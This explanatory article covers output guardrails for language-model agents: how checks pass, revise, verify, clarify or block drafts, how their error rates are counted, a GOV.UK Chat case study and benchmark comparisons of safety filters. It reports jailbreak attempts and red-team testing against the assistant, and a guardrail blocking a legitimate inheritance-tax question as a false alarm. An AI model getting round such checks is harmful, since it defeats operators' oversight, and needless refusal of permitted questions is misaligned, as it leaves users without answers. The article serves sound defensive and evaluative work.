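# Output guardrails for language-model agents: how automated checks pass, revise, verify, clarify or block a draft answer, and how often they err

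## What an output guardrail does and the five decisions it can take

A language model is a program that writes text, and an agent is a language model that can also act through tools its developer has connected, such as a search index, an order database or a payment system. An output guardrail checks the model's answer before it goes to a person or another system. The check runs outside the model, or at least in a separate call to it, so a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests is not an output guardrail, although a user may not be able to tell the two apart.

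Developers add guardrails because a model sometimes invents a fact, makes an offer its operator never made, or repeats private data. Training cannot prevent all of this, if only because the same reply can be forbidden at one shop and standard at another.

A *draft* is an answer or action that the model has proposed but the system has not yet released or carried out. A check evaluates the draft and returns a *verdict*, which may be a label, a score or a list of broken rules. The *decision* is what the system then does with the draft.

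### One question, from request to release

For example, a customer tells an online shop's assistant that her kettle has stopped working and asks for her money back. An input guardrail may check her message first, for instance to stop an obvious attack. The agent then fetches her order record and the shop's returns page, and the model drafts the answer "Yes, we will refund the full £40 to your card this week." One or more checks examine the draft, sometimes together with the fetched pages, and each returns a verdict. A few lines of ordinary code, or a dashboard setting, turn the verdicts into a decision before anything reaches the customer.

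*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this path at Uber. One guardrail checks each request before the agent receives it, and a second checks each reply before the customer sees it. The customer waits for both, so the team looked for a model that could respond in under 100 milliseconds. Neither guardrail checks what the agent does in between. In the kettle example, if the agent called the payment tool before it wrote its reply, blocking the reply would not reverse the £40 refund.

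Other products offer more places to check. Microsoft lists four for agents: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the output check runs only on the agent that gives the final answer, and developers should put validation next to any tool that has side effects.

Even a plain-text reply can go to places other than the user's screen. The software firm Netresearch recorded a design for checking model replies in *ADR-085* (2026) and corrected it a day later. In that first design, the guardrail removed secrets such as passwords from a reply only after another layer had written the unedited version to a cache, which kept it for 24 hours. Netresearch moved the check inside the storage layers, but it still does not cover replies that the system streams to the user as the model writes them.

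### The same verdict, different decisions

Guardrails AI publishes an open-source framework for checking model output. Its *OnFail Actions* gives an example in which a model returns "damn you!" and the output fails a check for toxic language. One setting determines what happens next.

| Setting | What the system does |
|---|---|
| reask | Sends the model the error message and asks for a new answer |
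| fix | Returns "you!" |
| fix-reask | Applies the fix, checks the result, and asks the model again if it still fails |
| filter | Returns nothing; in structured data, drops only the field that failed |
| refrain | Returns nothing |
| exception | Stops with an error |
| noop | Returns "damn you!" and logs the failure |

The verdict is the same in every row. A children's tutor and a tool for transcribing court testimony could run the same check and reasonably choose decisions at opposite ends of the table.

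A system can also be set to detect a violation and take no action. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service AWS, shows a record in which a violence filter has "detected" set to true and "action" set to NONE. This mode lets a company observe a check on its own traffic before letting it block answers. Pal and colleagues ran their guardrail in a similar shadow mode.

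A guardrail can also keep its diagnosis permanently separate from its decision. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents' tool calls in which an "unsafe" diagnosis serves only as a warning, since a fraud investigator may have good reason to save a phishing email. A separate permission judgement, made without the diagnosis, controls whether the action runs.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) puts the distinction into two functions, which (leaving out the index for the stage of the work) are

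$$(y, s) = f(m, C, M), \qquad (a, m') = \pi(y, s, m).$$

The classifier takes a message, its context and a long-term memory, and returns a category and a severity from 1 to 3. The policy uses these results to choose an action and, if the action needs one, produces a revised message. Severity 3 leads to refusal, and lower severities lead to redaction or repair. Developers can change how the product responds by replacing the policy, without changing the classifier.

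A system with several checks also needs a way to combine their results. In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), each check returns a yes-or-no violation and a reason. A configured policy maps each violation to an intervention, and where the interventions differ, the system applies the most restrictive one. That rule is predictable and needs no further model call, but one oversensitive check can hold up answers that all the others would pass.

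### Pass, revise, verify, clarify, block

To *pass* a draft is to release it unchanged. The kettle reply should pass if the order is recent, the returns page allows refunds for faults, and the shop lets its assistant commit to payments. A draft that fails a check still counts as passed if the guardrail logs the failure and releases the draft anyway.

To *revise* is to change the draft, or return it to the model with feedback, before release. Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to promise money. Code could swap the offending sentence for an approved one, or the complaint could go back to the model, which might then write, "You can request a refund here, and a colleague will reply within two days." A rewritten draft can break a rule too, so it needs checking again. The guard for a family of Polish language models in *PLLuM* (2025) can send a repair prompt and recheck the new answer before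 releasing it. Retries also need a limit. Netresearch allows one. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, a revision that still fails after the allowed attempts ends as a block.

If the agent wrote "£40" without opening the order record, the system can *verify* the draft, which means holding it while gathering more evidence or running a stronger check. Here it would fetch the record and compare the amount and the date. *QuadSentinel* (2025) uses a stronger check. A light model checks each draft first and passes only denials and unclear cases to a stronger model, which confirms the block or writes a safe replacement, so most drafts never need the second model.

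If the customer bought two kettles, one last week and one last year, and has not said which one broke, more checking will not help. The system has to *clarify*, which means asking her for the missing information instead of answering. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises earlier guard systems for having only two outputs, which leaves them no option but to hand the user every case they cannot resolve. Its own three outcomes are execute, ask and refuse. This separates a question, which the customer will answer, from a refusal, after which she will give up.

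To *block* is to withhold the draft and instead refuse, send a stock message or hand the conversation to a person. If the draft promises to send the £40 to a stranger's card, the shop should block it. In NVIDIA's guardrail software, a setting determines whether a block returns a stock sentence or raises an error that the application must handle.

These five decisions are a working classification, and products divide the outcomes differently. Pal and colleagues use two outcomes, allow and block. Netresearch has five "verdicts": allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny. Redact and retry are both forms of revision, and none of the five corresponds to clarifying. The seven settings of Guardrails AI reduce to passing, revising and blocking. Human approval fits the classification least well. Kachuee and colleagues, for example, pause an action until the user consents. This is closer to verifying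 than to clarifying, because the user supplies permission rather than a missing fact.

### Four kinds of check, and which one has the last word

The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as a pattern to match, a list of banned words, or a schema (a description of the fields and formats that an output must have). LangChain's *Guardrails*, documentation for an agent-building framework, lists a credit card number detector that also applies the Luhn test, an arithmetic check that valid card numbers pass. Rules work well on text with a definite form. A rule that flags "refund" beside a sum of money would catch the kettle draft, but it would also flag "we cannot refund the £40" and miss "you'll have your money back by Friday".

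A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to assign a label or score. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, and the small model by Hu and colleagues are both of this type. Hu and colleagues' model saves time by outputting scores directly instead of writing an explanation.

A general language model can also act as a judge. The developer writes out the policy and asks the model whether the draft complies; in LangChain's sample code the judge must answer only SAFE or UNSAFE. Changing the policy then means editing a paragraph, not training a new model. This flexibility decided the matter at Uber, where Pal and colleagues compared a general model with three alternatives: similarity to stored examples, a specially trained classifier, and a mixture of similarity search and a general model. The trained classifier did worse on agents absent from its training data, and the stored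 examples needed constant upkeep. (They call the winner an "LLM-based classifier", so the border between a classifier and a judge is loose.)

A logical solver works on formulas. The shop might write its rule as "a refund requires that at most 30 days have passed since delivery". If the draft grants a refund and the record shows 45 days, the solver derives a contradiction. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which have seven types of result, work this way. The deduction is exact, but something, usually a language model, must first translate the English sentences into formulas, and the translation can be wrong.

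Fast rules usually run first, so the system can skip the model call when a rule settles the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common production order as a pattern filter, then a trained classifier, then validators for business rules and format. In timings by Hu and colleagues, explicit rules took 0.01 milliseconds on average, and the model's permission judgement took about 75 milliseconds.

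A rule can override the model without running first, however. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a maker of workflow software, the rules run after the model. In its example, a user submits a product review that contains an email address. The model labels it safe, a rule against contact details changes the label to "block", and the log keeps the model's reasoning for later audit. The argument for letting rules override the model is that an attacker can persuade a model with carefully written text, whereas a pattern either matches or does not. This argument is good when the match is itself the violation, as with an email address on a site that bans them, but poor for a word like "refund", whose presence alone doesn't show a violation.

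### Allowed, supported and true

A *policy check* tests whether a draft obeys stated rules on what the assistant may say or do. An *evidence check* tests whether the supplied sources support the draft's claims, but neither check tests whether those claims are true.

Suppose the assistant writes, "Your kettle has a two-year guarantee." The shop's rules let it discuss guarantees, so the policy check finds no violation. But neither the order record nor the returns page mentions a guarantee, so the claim is unsupported, though it may be true.

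Suppose the agent writes, "You can return the kettle within 60 days." The returns page gives 60 days, so an evidence check finds full support. But the shop cut the period to 30 days last month and nobody updated the page. The draft is allowed and matches its source, but it is false, and comparing it more closely with the page would not reveal the error.

Products do not always keep these questions apart. Microsoft lists "groundedness", its term for support by sources, in the same menu of risks as hate and violence. Krausz (2026) separates them more carefully in *The verification.* Constraint Family*, an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is still a work in progress. It labels each claim verified, contradicted, indeterminate or not evaluated, and a separate gate then returns a decision to act or halt. It also measures the age of evidence from the moment of retrieval.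 That would expose a copy saved last year, but not the shop's stale page, because the agent fetched that page a second ago.

### Counting the errors

A check errs when it flags an acceptable draft (a *false alarm*) or lets an unacceptable one through (a *miss*). The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 drafts from the shop's assistant.

| | Check flags it | Check does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
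| Unacceptable draft | 450 | 50 (misses) | 500 |
| Acceptable draft | 380 (false alarms) | 9,120 | 9,500 |

The *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable drafts that the check fails to flag, here 50 of 500, or 10%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable drafts that it flags, here 380 of 9,500, or 4%. Pal and colleagues call these the false-approved and false-blocked rates, names that suit a system that blocks every draft it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all drafts that are unacceptable before any check runs, here 5%.

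Accuracy, the share of all drafts that the check judges correctly, is 95.7% in this table. A check that never flagged anything would score 95%, so accuracy alone is of very little use when bad drafts are rare.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of drafts that are unacceptable. Of the 830 flagged drafts, 450 are unacceptable, a little over half. If only 0.5% of drafts were unacceptable and both error rates stayed the same, the check would catch 45 bad drafts and raise 398 false alarms, so about nine flags in ten would be wrong. Adding checks raises the overall false alarm rate if any one of them can stop a draft. Three checks that err independently, each with a 4% false alarm rate, together flag about 11.5% of acceptable drafts.

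Many checks produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes. Suppose the shop raises its threshold, and false alarms fall from 380 to 95 while misses rise from 50 to 125. Then 285 more customers get their answer without interference and 75 more get a bad one. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a flag triggers, because a false alarm that leads to a quick look at the order record does far less harm than one that leads to a refusal. A system can also set two thresholds. *GuardianAgent* (2026) releases actions that score below the lower one, refuses those above the upper one and rewrites those in between. The middle range is wider for sensitive data.

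AWS and Microsoft label the strictness of their content filters in opposite ways. AWS's strictest setting is HIGH strength, which blocks content even when the filter's confidence is low. Microsoft's is "Low", which flags everything from low severity upwards.

A threshold can remove both kinds of error only if the check separates good drafts from bad ones perfectly, and for some policies no program can do that. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on email addresses, defined by a pattern, meets that condition. When a policy does not meet it, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Real products cap the length of a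 reply, so the set of possible outputs is finite and the theorem formally doesn't apply, but nobody could write out the list of good and bad replies needed to build a perfect guard this way.

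## GOV.UK Chat: a government assistant that filters its answers

GOV.UK Chat is an assistant in the British government's mobile app that answers questions about tax, benefits, driving licences and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype in July 2023. It opened the assistant to app users on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. GOV.UK Chat cannot make a payment or decide a claim, so a bad draft can cause harm only through its effect on the person who reads it. GDS has published the design in some detail, including its reasons for adding an output guardrail, but it keeps the guardrail's rules private.

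### From question to released answer

Suppose a user asks, "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a taxpayer's reference number). Ordinary code first searches the question for personal data, such as an email address or a run of 16 digits that could be a card number. A single match is enough to reject the question, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GDS's parent ministry. A separate model call tests for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into breaking its instructions, and returns pass or fail.

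The model also has to classify each message, a step that the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls "question routing". Developers give the model a fixed set of tools, each representing a response strategy, and the model calls the one that fits. It treats "Hi, how are you?" as a greeting and handles requests for advice separately. Published guidance can answer the UTR question, so that question goes on to a search.

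The search covers only part of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, because GDS leaves out whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data. In October 2025 that left about 100,000 pages, which GDS had split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. (At launch the government gave the number of pages as 80,000.) An embedding model turns each passage, and the user's question, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system retrieves the passages closest to the question and re-ranks them by type of document, to favour current and authoritative pages.

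Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then drafts an answer. Its instructions are to use only the retrieved guidance and to cite it. If the guidance covers only part of the question, it writes a partial answer and points to the nearest relevant page.

The output guardrail is a second call to a language model, which receives the draft and a numbered list of rules. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, technical documentation last updated in April 2026, the model returns "False | None" if it detects no violation. If it detects violations of rules 3 and 4, for example, it returns "True" followed by "3, 4", and ordinary code converts those numbers into names. The user receives the answer only if it passes.

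The verdict doesn't include a reason. A developer who wants one can paste the same prompts into Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model to explain the verdict. The explanation may help the developer find a badly worded rule, but the model writes it afterwards, so it may not describe what produced the original verdict.

This guardrail appears to use only two of the five decisions, pass and block. GDS's published descriptions don't include a step that sends a failed draft back to the model for revision. The assistant can ask a clarifying question, but it seems to do so during routing, before there is a draft to check.

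The documentation lists personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules exclude. According to DSIT's record, the check also filters for advice, language, tone and quality. The full list is in a private code repository.

### Why GDS put all the rules into one call

The Government Digital Service (GDS) decided on the guardrail in July 2024, after its red team, the testers who try to make a system misbehave, had found problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewriting the model's instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records three options.

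| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Several model calls, one for each rule | Transparent and flexible; each rule can use a different model | Slower and more expensive; more likely to hit the provider's usage limits |
| One model call with all the rules in one prompt | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent; a complex prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned (trained further) on example questions and answers | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs a large training set and retraining; costs more to run |

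The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o so that it could meet the date of a live pilot. It reported "good results for accuracy" in testing, but the record gives no figures. The record also contains little evidence comparing this option with fine-tuning. The team cited preliminary work on an older model, GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that without a finished fine-tuned model there would be no evidence-based comparison. The record supports the view that a single call was cheap and good enough by the deadline, but it doesn't establish that this was the most accurate option.

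False alarms still add up across several checks when they are combined in one call, because each numbered rule can stop the answer. The rules also share a prompt, so an edit to one could change how the model applies another. The record left the order and relative importance of the rules for later investigation.

The team worried most about false alarms. It accepted that misses would also do harm, but judged this "acceptable in a closed pilot".

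The April 2026 documentation still describes a single call for all the rules, though the numbered verdict provides some of the transparency the team expected to lose. Claude has since replaced GPT-4o, and GDS has added question routing and worked on the guardrails with lawyers, content designers and the government's AI Security Institute. The original reason for tolerating misses, that the pilot was closed, no longer applies because anyone with the app and a government login can now use the assistant.

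### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots and reported both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The first began in November 2024, with links to the assistant from 30 pages of business guidance. The second, in October 2025, put the assistant in a test version of the app. Together they had 10,777 users, who asked 26,508 questions.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
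|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Review of answers | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 conversations | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| User research | 99 usability tests, 576 surveys, 15 diaries | 144 people in a speed study, 12 observed sessions, 45 survey responses |

In the best-known result, accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. GDS adds that "inaccurate" answers often addressed only some parts of a question, so the remaining 10% includes both incomplete and false answers, but GDS does not give the proportions.

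These figures describe the whole assistant. Between the first benchmark and the last, GDS changed the model, the search, the instructions and the handling of questions, and it credits the gain to its data scientists and to better models. The guardrail may or may not have contributed by blocking some bad drafts. To find out, GDS would have to run the same questions with the guardrail on and off, and compare the accuracy of the released answers and the number of questions left unanswered.

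In the web pilot, the assistant could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, and some of those people got no answer. GDS then let the assistant ask a clarifying question when a question was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions, but GDS does not give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The other 12% presumably includes failed searches and refusals during routing as well as blocked drafts. If so, the output guardrail blocks answers to at most 12% of in-scope questions, and probably far fewer, but nobody outside GDS can tell how many of those blocks are mistakes.

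The Government Digital Service (GDS) counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, about 2% of all questions, and reports that its guardrails prevented every one. Its own testers had earlier succeeded in jailbreaking the system, and the team strengthened the guardrails as a result, according to *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024).

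None of the 508 jailbreak attempts succeeded, which is encouraging. But the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% if the attempts were independent and typical of future ones, and it could be higher for a determined attacker. GDS also does not explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only those its own checker flagged, the total would leave out any jailbreak the checker missed. According to DSIT's record, outside testers found the system resilient overall but noted that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

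There appears to be no published false alarm rate or miss rate for the output guardrail. DSIT's record mentions precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of bad cases that a check catches, or 100% minus the miss rate) for the parts of the system that classify text, but it gives no values. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has the means to calculate both rates. Its public tool *govuk-chat-evaluation*, published without results, tests one component at a time. GOV.UK Chat also stores questions, answers and individual model responses for 12 months, which should include the drafts that users never saw. Reviewers could estimate both rates by reading separate random samples of blocked and released drafts.

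### Streaming and the finished answer

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users tolerated this, but they were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. GDS is therefore considering streaming answers as the model writes them, which users liked in tests. It has not yet introduced streaming because it would have to redesign some of its guardrails, and it expects that to be substantial work.

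Streaming conflicts with the output guardrail because the guardrail needs a complete draft, and streaming shows the user the start of an answer before the rest is written. If the check then fails, the system can only retract text the user has already seen.

Some rules are easier than others to enforce while an answer is still streaming. If a rule bans email addresses, nothing written after an address can make the answer acceptable, so code can stop the stream there, provided it holds back a few words in case an address is still incomplete. A rule that an answer on childcare support must mention the income limit is harder to enforce. If the first two sentences omit the limit, the third may still include it, so no check can establish that the answer breaks the rule until the answer ends. Most rules against misleading answers also require the complete text, because a later sentence can correct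 a false impression or create one.

Umbraco, which makes website software, divides its guardrails similarly. Pattern checks run while the answer streams, and model-based checks run after it finishes. The model-based checks cannot locate the offending words, so a rule that should remove them only issues a warning.

Another design would show each sentence or paragraph only after it had passed a check. The user would see the opening sooner than now, but every answer would need several model calls, and GDS chose a single call in 2024 to avoid that cost and delay. The checks would still not detect something missing from the answer as a whole.

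### The £99,000 question

Dan Neidle, a tax expert and founder of Tax Policy Associates, tested the assistant for *The Times* at its May 2026 launch. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports two of his questions. In one, he asked whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his right to tax-free childcare, a scheme worth up to £2,000 a year for each child. The assistant answered that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

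It does have an income limit, which is £100,000 for each parent. The conclusion may still have been right, because Barking and Dagenham Council's *Myth busting Q&A factsheet* (2022) says parents can earn "up to £100k each", which would put someone on exactly £100,000 within the limit. But the reason given was false, and the reason matters more than the conclusion to a parent that close to the limit.

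The limit applies to adjusted net income, not just salary, as Professional Paraplanner's *Frozen childcare threshold catches more families* points out. Pension contributions can lower that figure, and a little other income can push it over the limit. In an example from AJ Bell's *Beat the £100,000 tax trap*, a parent of two who earns £99,000 and receives a £2,000 bonus loses £4,000 of tax-free childcare and £22,880 of funded nursery hours. Someone who believed there was no limit would have no reason to check their income.

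Judging by the three published examples, the output guardrail would not be expected to stop such an answer, which contained no personal data, illegal advice or political rhetoric. This is an inference, since the full configuration is private and DSIT's record does mention a filter for quality. The guardrail may also have a rule against misleading answers, in which case it failed to catch this one.

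That could happen because the second call may not receive the retrieved guidance. The documentation describes it only as comparing the draft with a set of rules. A model given only the sentence "the scheme does not have an upper income limit" can only rely on its training to detect the error. An evidence check with the right GOV.UK page could find the contradiction.

An omission is harder to catch. Suppose the answer had been, "Yes, you can still get tax-free childcare on £100,000." It breaks no rule against personal data or politics, and guidance that allows earnings up to £100,000 supports it, so neither a policy check of the kind GDS documents nor an evidence check would flag it. But it doesn't warn the parent that earning one more pound would end the entitlement. Catching that omission would require checking whether the answer leaves out anything this particular reader needs to know.

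GDS looks for such faults when it evaluates the system. Its six criteria include groundedness in the retrieved guidance and factual completeness, which means including all necessary detail. But GDS describes these as measures for comparing versions of the assistant, not as conditions that each answer must meet before release. Such an evaluation can show how often answers fall short, but it does not block individual answers that do.

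### Other answers, and a refusal

Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The assistant said this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called that "stupid", because the tax does not apply to a MacBook.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the assistant more systematically in May 2026 by asking it a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises the assistant's answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

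A third question asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 should return a winter heating payment. The assistant began with a firm "No", which is correct only if the person's total taxable income, including any beyond the pension, is no more than £35,000. The answer then recommended checking the threshold, so a guardrail that reads the whole draft might reasonably pass it, but a person who reads only the first line could be misinformed. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, although LITRG used a much smaller sample than GDS and tested only tax questions.

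The consumer organisation Which? ran into the opposite problem when its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant told her that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, it said that the response did not meet the content guidelines because it might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. The earlier refusals seem to have come from question routing and the third from the output guardrail, which would mean that the model had written an answer and the check had blocked it.

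That block was a false alarm if the draft explained exemptions that GOV.UK already publishes, but it was correct if the draft recommended a course of action, because GDS does not want the assistant to give advice. The writer followed the message's instruction to rephrase her question, but this did not help. She could have learned which of the two objections applied from a more specific message, but in 2024 GDS had chosen to use one general message rather than name the rule.

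### The government's reply and later developments

National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that DSIT disputed that the answers were misleading and called them appropriate responses to Neidle's questions. That defence could cover the assistant's conclusion on childcare if exactly £100,000 is within the limit, but not its statement that the scheme has no upper limit. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that the assistant had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was more accurate than "the human context", by which he seems to have meant government staff. The published pilots include no comparison with call-centre staff that would support this.

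The government also relies on users to check the answers. Every answer links to its sources and carries a reminder to consult them. DSIT's transparency record lists this check by the user under "human review". In effect, the service releases the answer first and leaves verification to users, who are unlikely to notice a missing condition. Which? explains that users remain liable for tax they underpay after a wrong answer, and that the repeated warnings make it unlikely that they could use the error to avoid a penalty.

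Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, GDS's launch announcement, reports more than 15,000 questions from 7,800 people in the first weeks, and performance matching the recent pilot. If GOV.UK Chat answered most of those questions and one answer in ten fell short of the standard, well over a thousand answers were substandard, though many of these would have been incomplete rather than false.

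Later coverage has more on the limits of the assistant's sources than on how well the guardrail works. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' professional body, notes that the assistant draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not its internal manuals, which makes it less suitable for complex cases. In July, Cummings (2026), who directs GOV.UK's products at GDS, assured users in *GOV.UK app* that answers come only from official content, "so you know the information is up to date", though the childcare answer also came from a system restricted to official content. She added that her team is exploring agents that could help people complete tasks as well as answer their questions.

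## How often safety filters err: the benchmark comparisons

Outsiders cannot reliably measure how often GOV.UK Chat's guardrail errs, because its rules are private. Safety filters, which are models that check text for general kinds of harm such as threats or hate speech, are easier to study because several companies let anyone download theirs. Researchers can run many filters on the same examples and count the errors.

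### From a list of harms to a verdict

A safety filter starts from a written policy, usually a list of harm categories with a short definition of each. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 18 filters, lists the categories for Google's ShieldGemma as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Advice on insider trading isn't on that list, so ShieldGemma is working as designed if it passes such advice.

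The developers then train a language model on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Google used 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma, and Alibaba used 2.8 million for a newer filter, YuFeng-XGuard. A developer can also skip the training and write the policy into a general model's instructions.

Either way, the model predicts the next word, and the software turns that prediction into a score. Suppose the model gives the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over words that do not matter here. The score is

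$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75.$$

The filter flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Some commercial filters return only the verdict, so customers cannot see how close a text was to the threshold.

### Four filters and six general models on the same items

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four dedicated filters and six general-purpose models on the same set of about 1,400 items, with about 200 drawn from each of seven existing test sets. Half the items from each set were harmful.

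| Test set | Text to judge | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt with a model's response | Any of 14 kinds of harm |
| XSTest | A user's prompt | An unsafe request, as against a safe one that resembles it |
| Ethics | A described action | An immoral action |
| WildGuard | A prompt, sometimes adversarial | A harmful request |
| Aegis | A prompt or an interaction | A violation of any listed category |
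| ToxiChat | A query or a dialogue | Toxic content |
| ToxiGen | A statement about a group | A human toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

Only BeaverTails always pairs a prompt with a model's response, which is what an output guardrail has to judge. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how well these models classify harmful text in general than of how well they judge draft answers.

Hu kept the labels that came with each set and converted them to "flag" or "do not flag". The general models had to choose between A (flag) and B (do not flag) and state their confidence, while each dedicated filter ran in its usual format. The rates below are averages over six sets. Hu left out Ethics because safety filters are not meant to judge whether an action is moral.

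| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B (Ai2) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B (NVIDIA) | 18.7% | 16.7% |

(The "8B" in a name means eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.)

All four filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also missed far more harmful items than that average, while WildGuard missed fewer.

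But the models averaged in the first row differed greatly. Across all seven sets, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the mean false alarm rate of the other five on the six sets would be about 23%. The largest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged about 20% of harmless items on those sets and missed about 9% of harmful ones. Aegis had a similar false alarm rate but missed about twice as many harmful items, so training a model specially for moderation did not guarantee a better result than giving a larger model a generic instruction.

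Small changes to the instruction can also change the error rates. When Hu swapped the letters A and B, so that B meant "flag", the false alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. After the same swap, OLMo-2-7B missed 2% of the immoral actions in Ethics instead of 80%, but it flagged 73% of the acceptable ones. A developer who uses a general model as a judge would have to measure its error rates again after even a trivial edit to the prompt.

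Hu's study dates from September 2026, but the four filters date from 2024, so the table does not show how well the best current filters perform.

### What the rates mean when harmful drafts are rare

Half of Hu's items are harmful, and at that proportion about 93% of Llama Guard 3's flags would be correct. Most drafts produced for a shop or a tax helpline are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts are harmful and the filter's error rates stay the same. Llama Guard 3 would then flag about 66 of the harmful drafts (65.5%) and about 475 of the 9,900 harmless ones (4.8%), so about 12% of its 541 flags would be correct.

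| Model | Harmful drafts caught (of 100) | Harmless drafts flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 475 | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 89 | 1,297 | 6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 376 | 12% |
| Aegis 7B | 83 | 1,851 | 4% |
| General-purpose models (mean rates) | 82 | 3,257 | 2% |

WildGuard was the best of the four filters on Hu's balanced items if misses and false alarms count equally, but here it stops nearly 1,300 harmless drafts. Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%, a seventh of the measured rate, for half of its flags to be correct.

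A filter can still do some good when most of its flags are wrong. Blocking every draft that Llama Guard 3 flags cuts the harmful share of released drafts from 1% to just under 0.4%. But it also withholds 475 good answers to stop 66 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing a bad answer does more than about seven times as much harm as withholding a good one.

### Holding the doubtful cases

Many systems could avoid some of these errors by acting only on verdicts the filter is confident about and sending the rest to a person. This works if the filter's low-confidence verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

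A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 90% of the items to which it assigns 90% confidence. Hu measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. The calculation sorts items into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

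$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The six general models averaged 0.205 across the six benchmark sets, where zero is a perfect score, and all were overconfident. The dedicated filters did better, with scores from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.127, because its confidence matched its performance fairly closely, but it missed more harmful content than any of the others.

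Developers can correct overconfidence with a method called temperature scaling. The raw score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the method divides it by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting it back:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{P(\text{do not flag})}.$$

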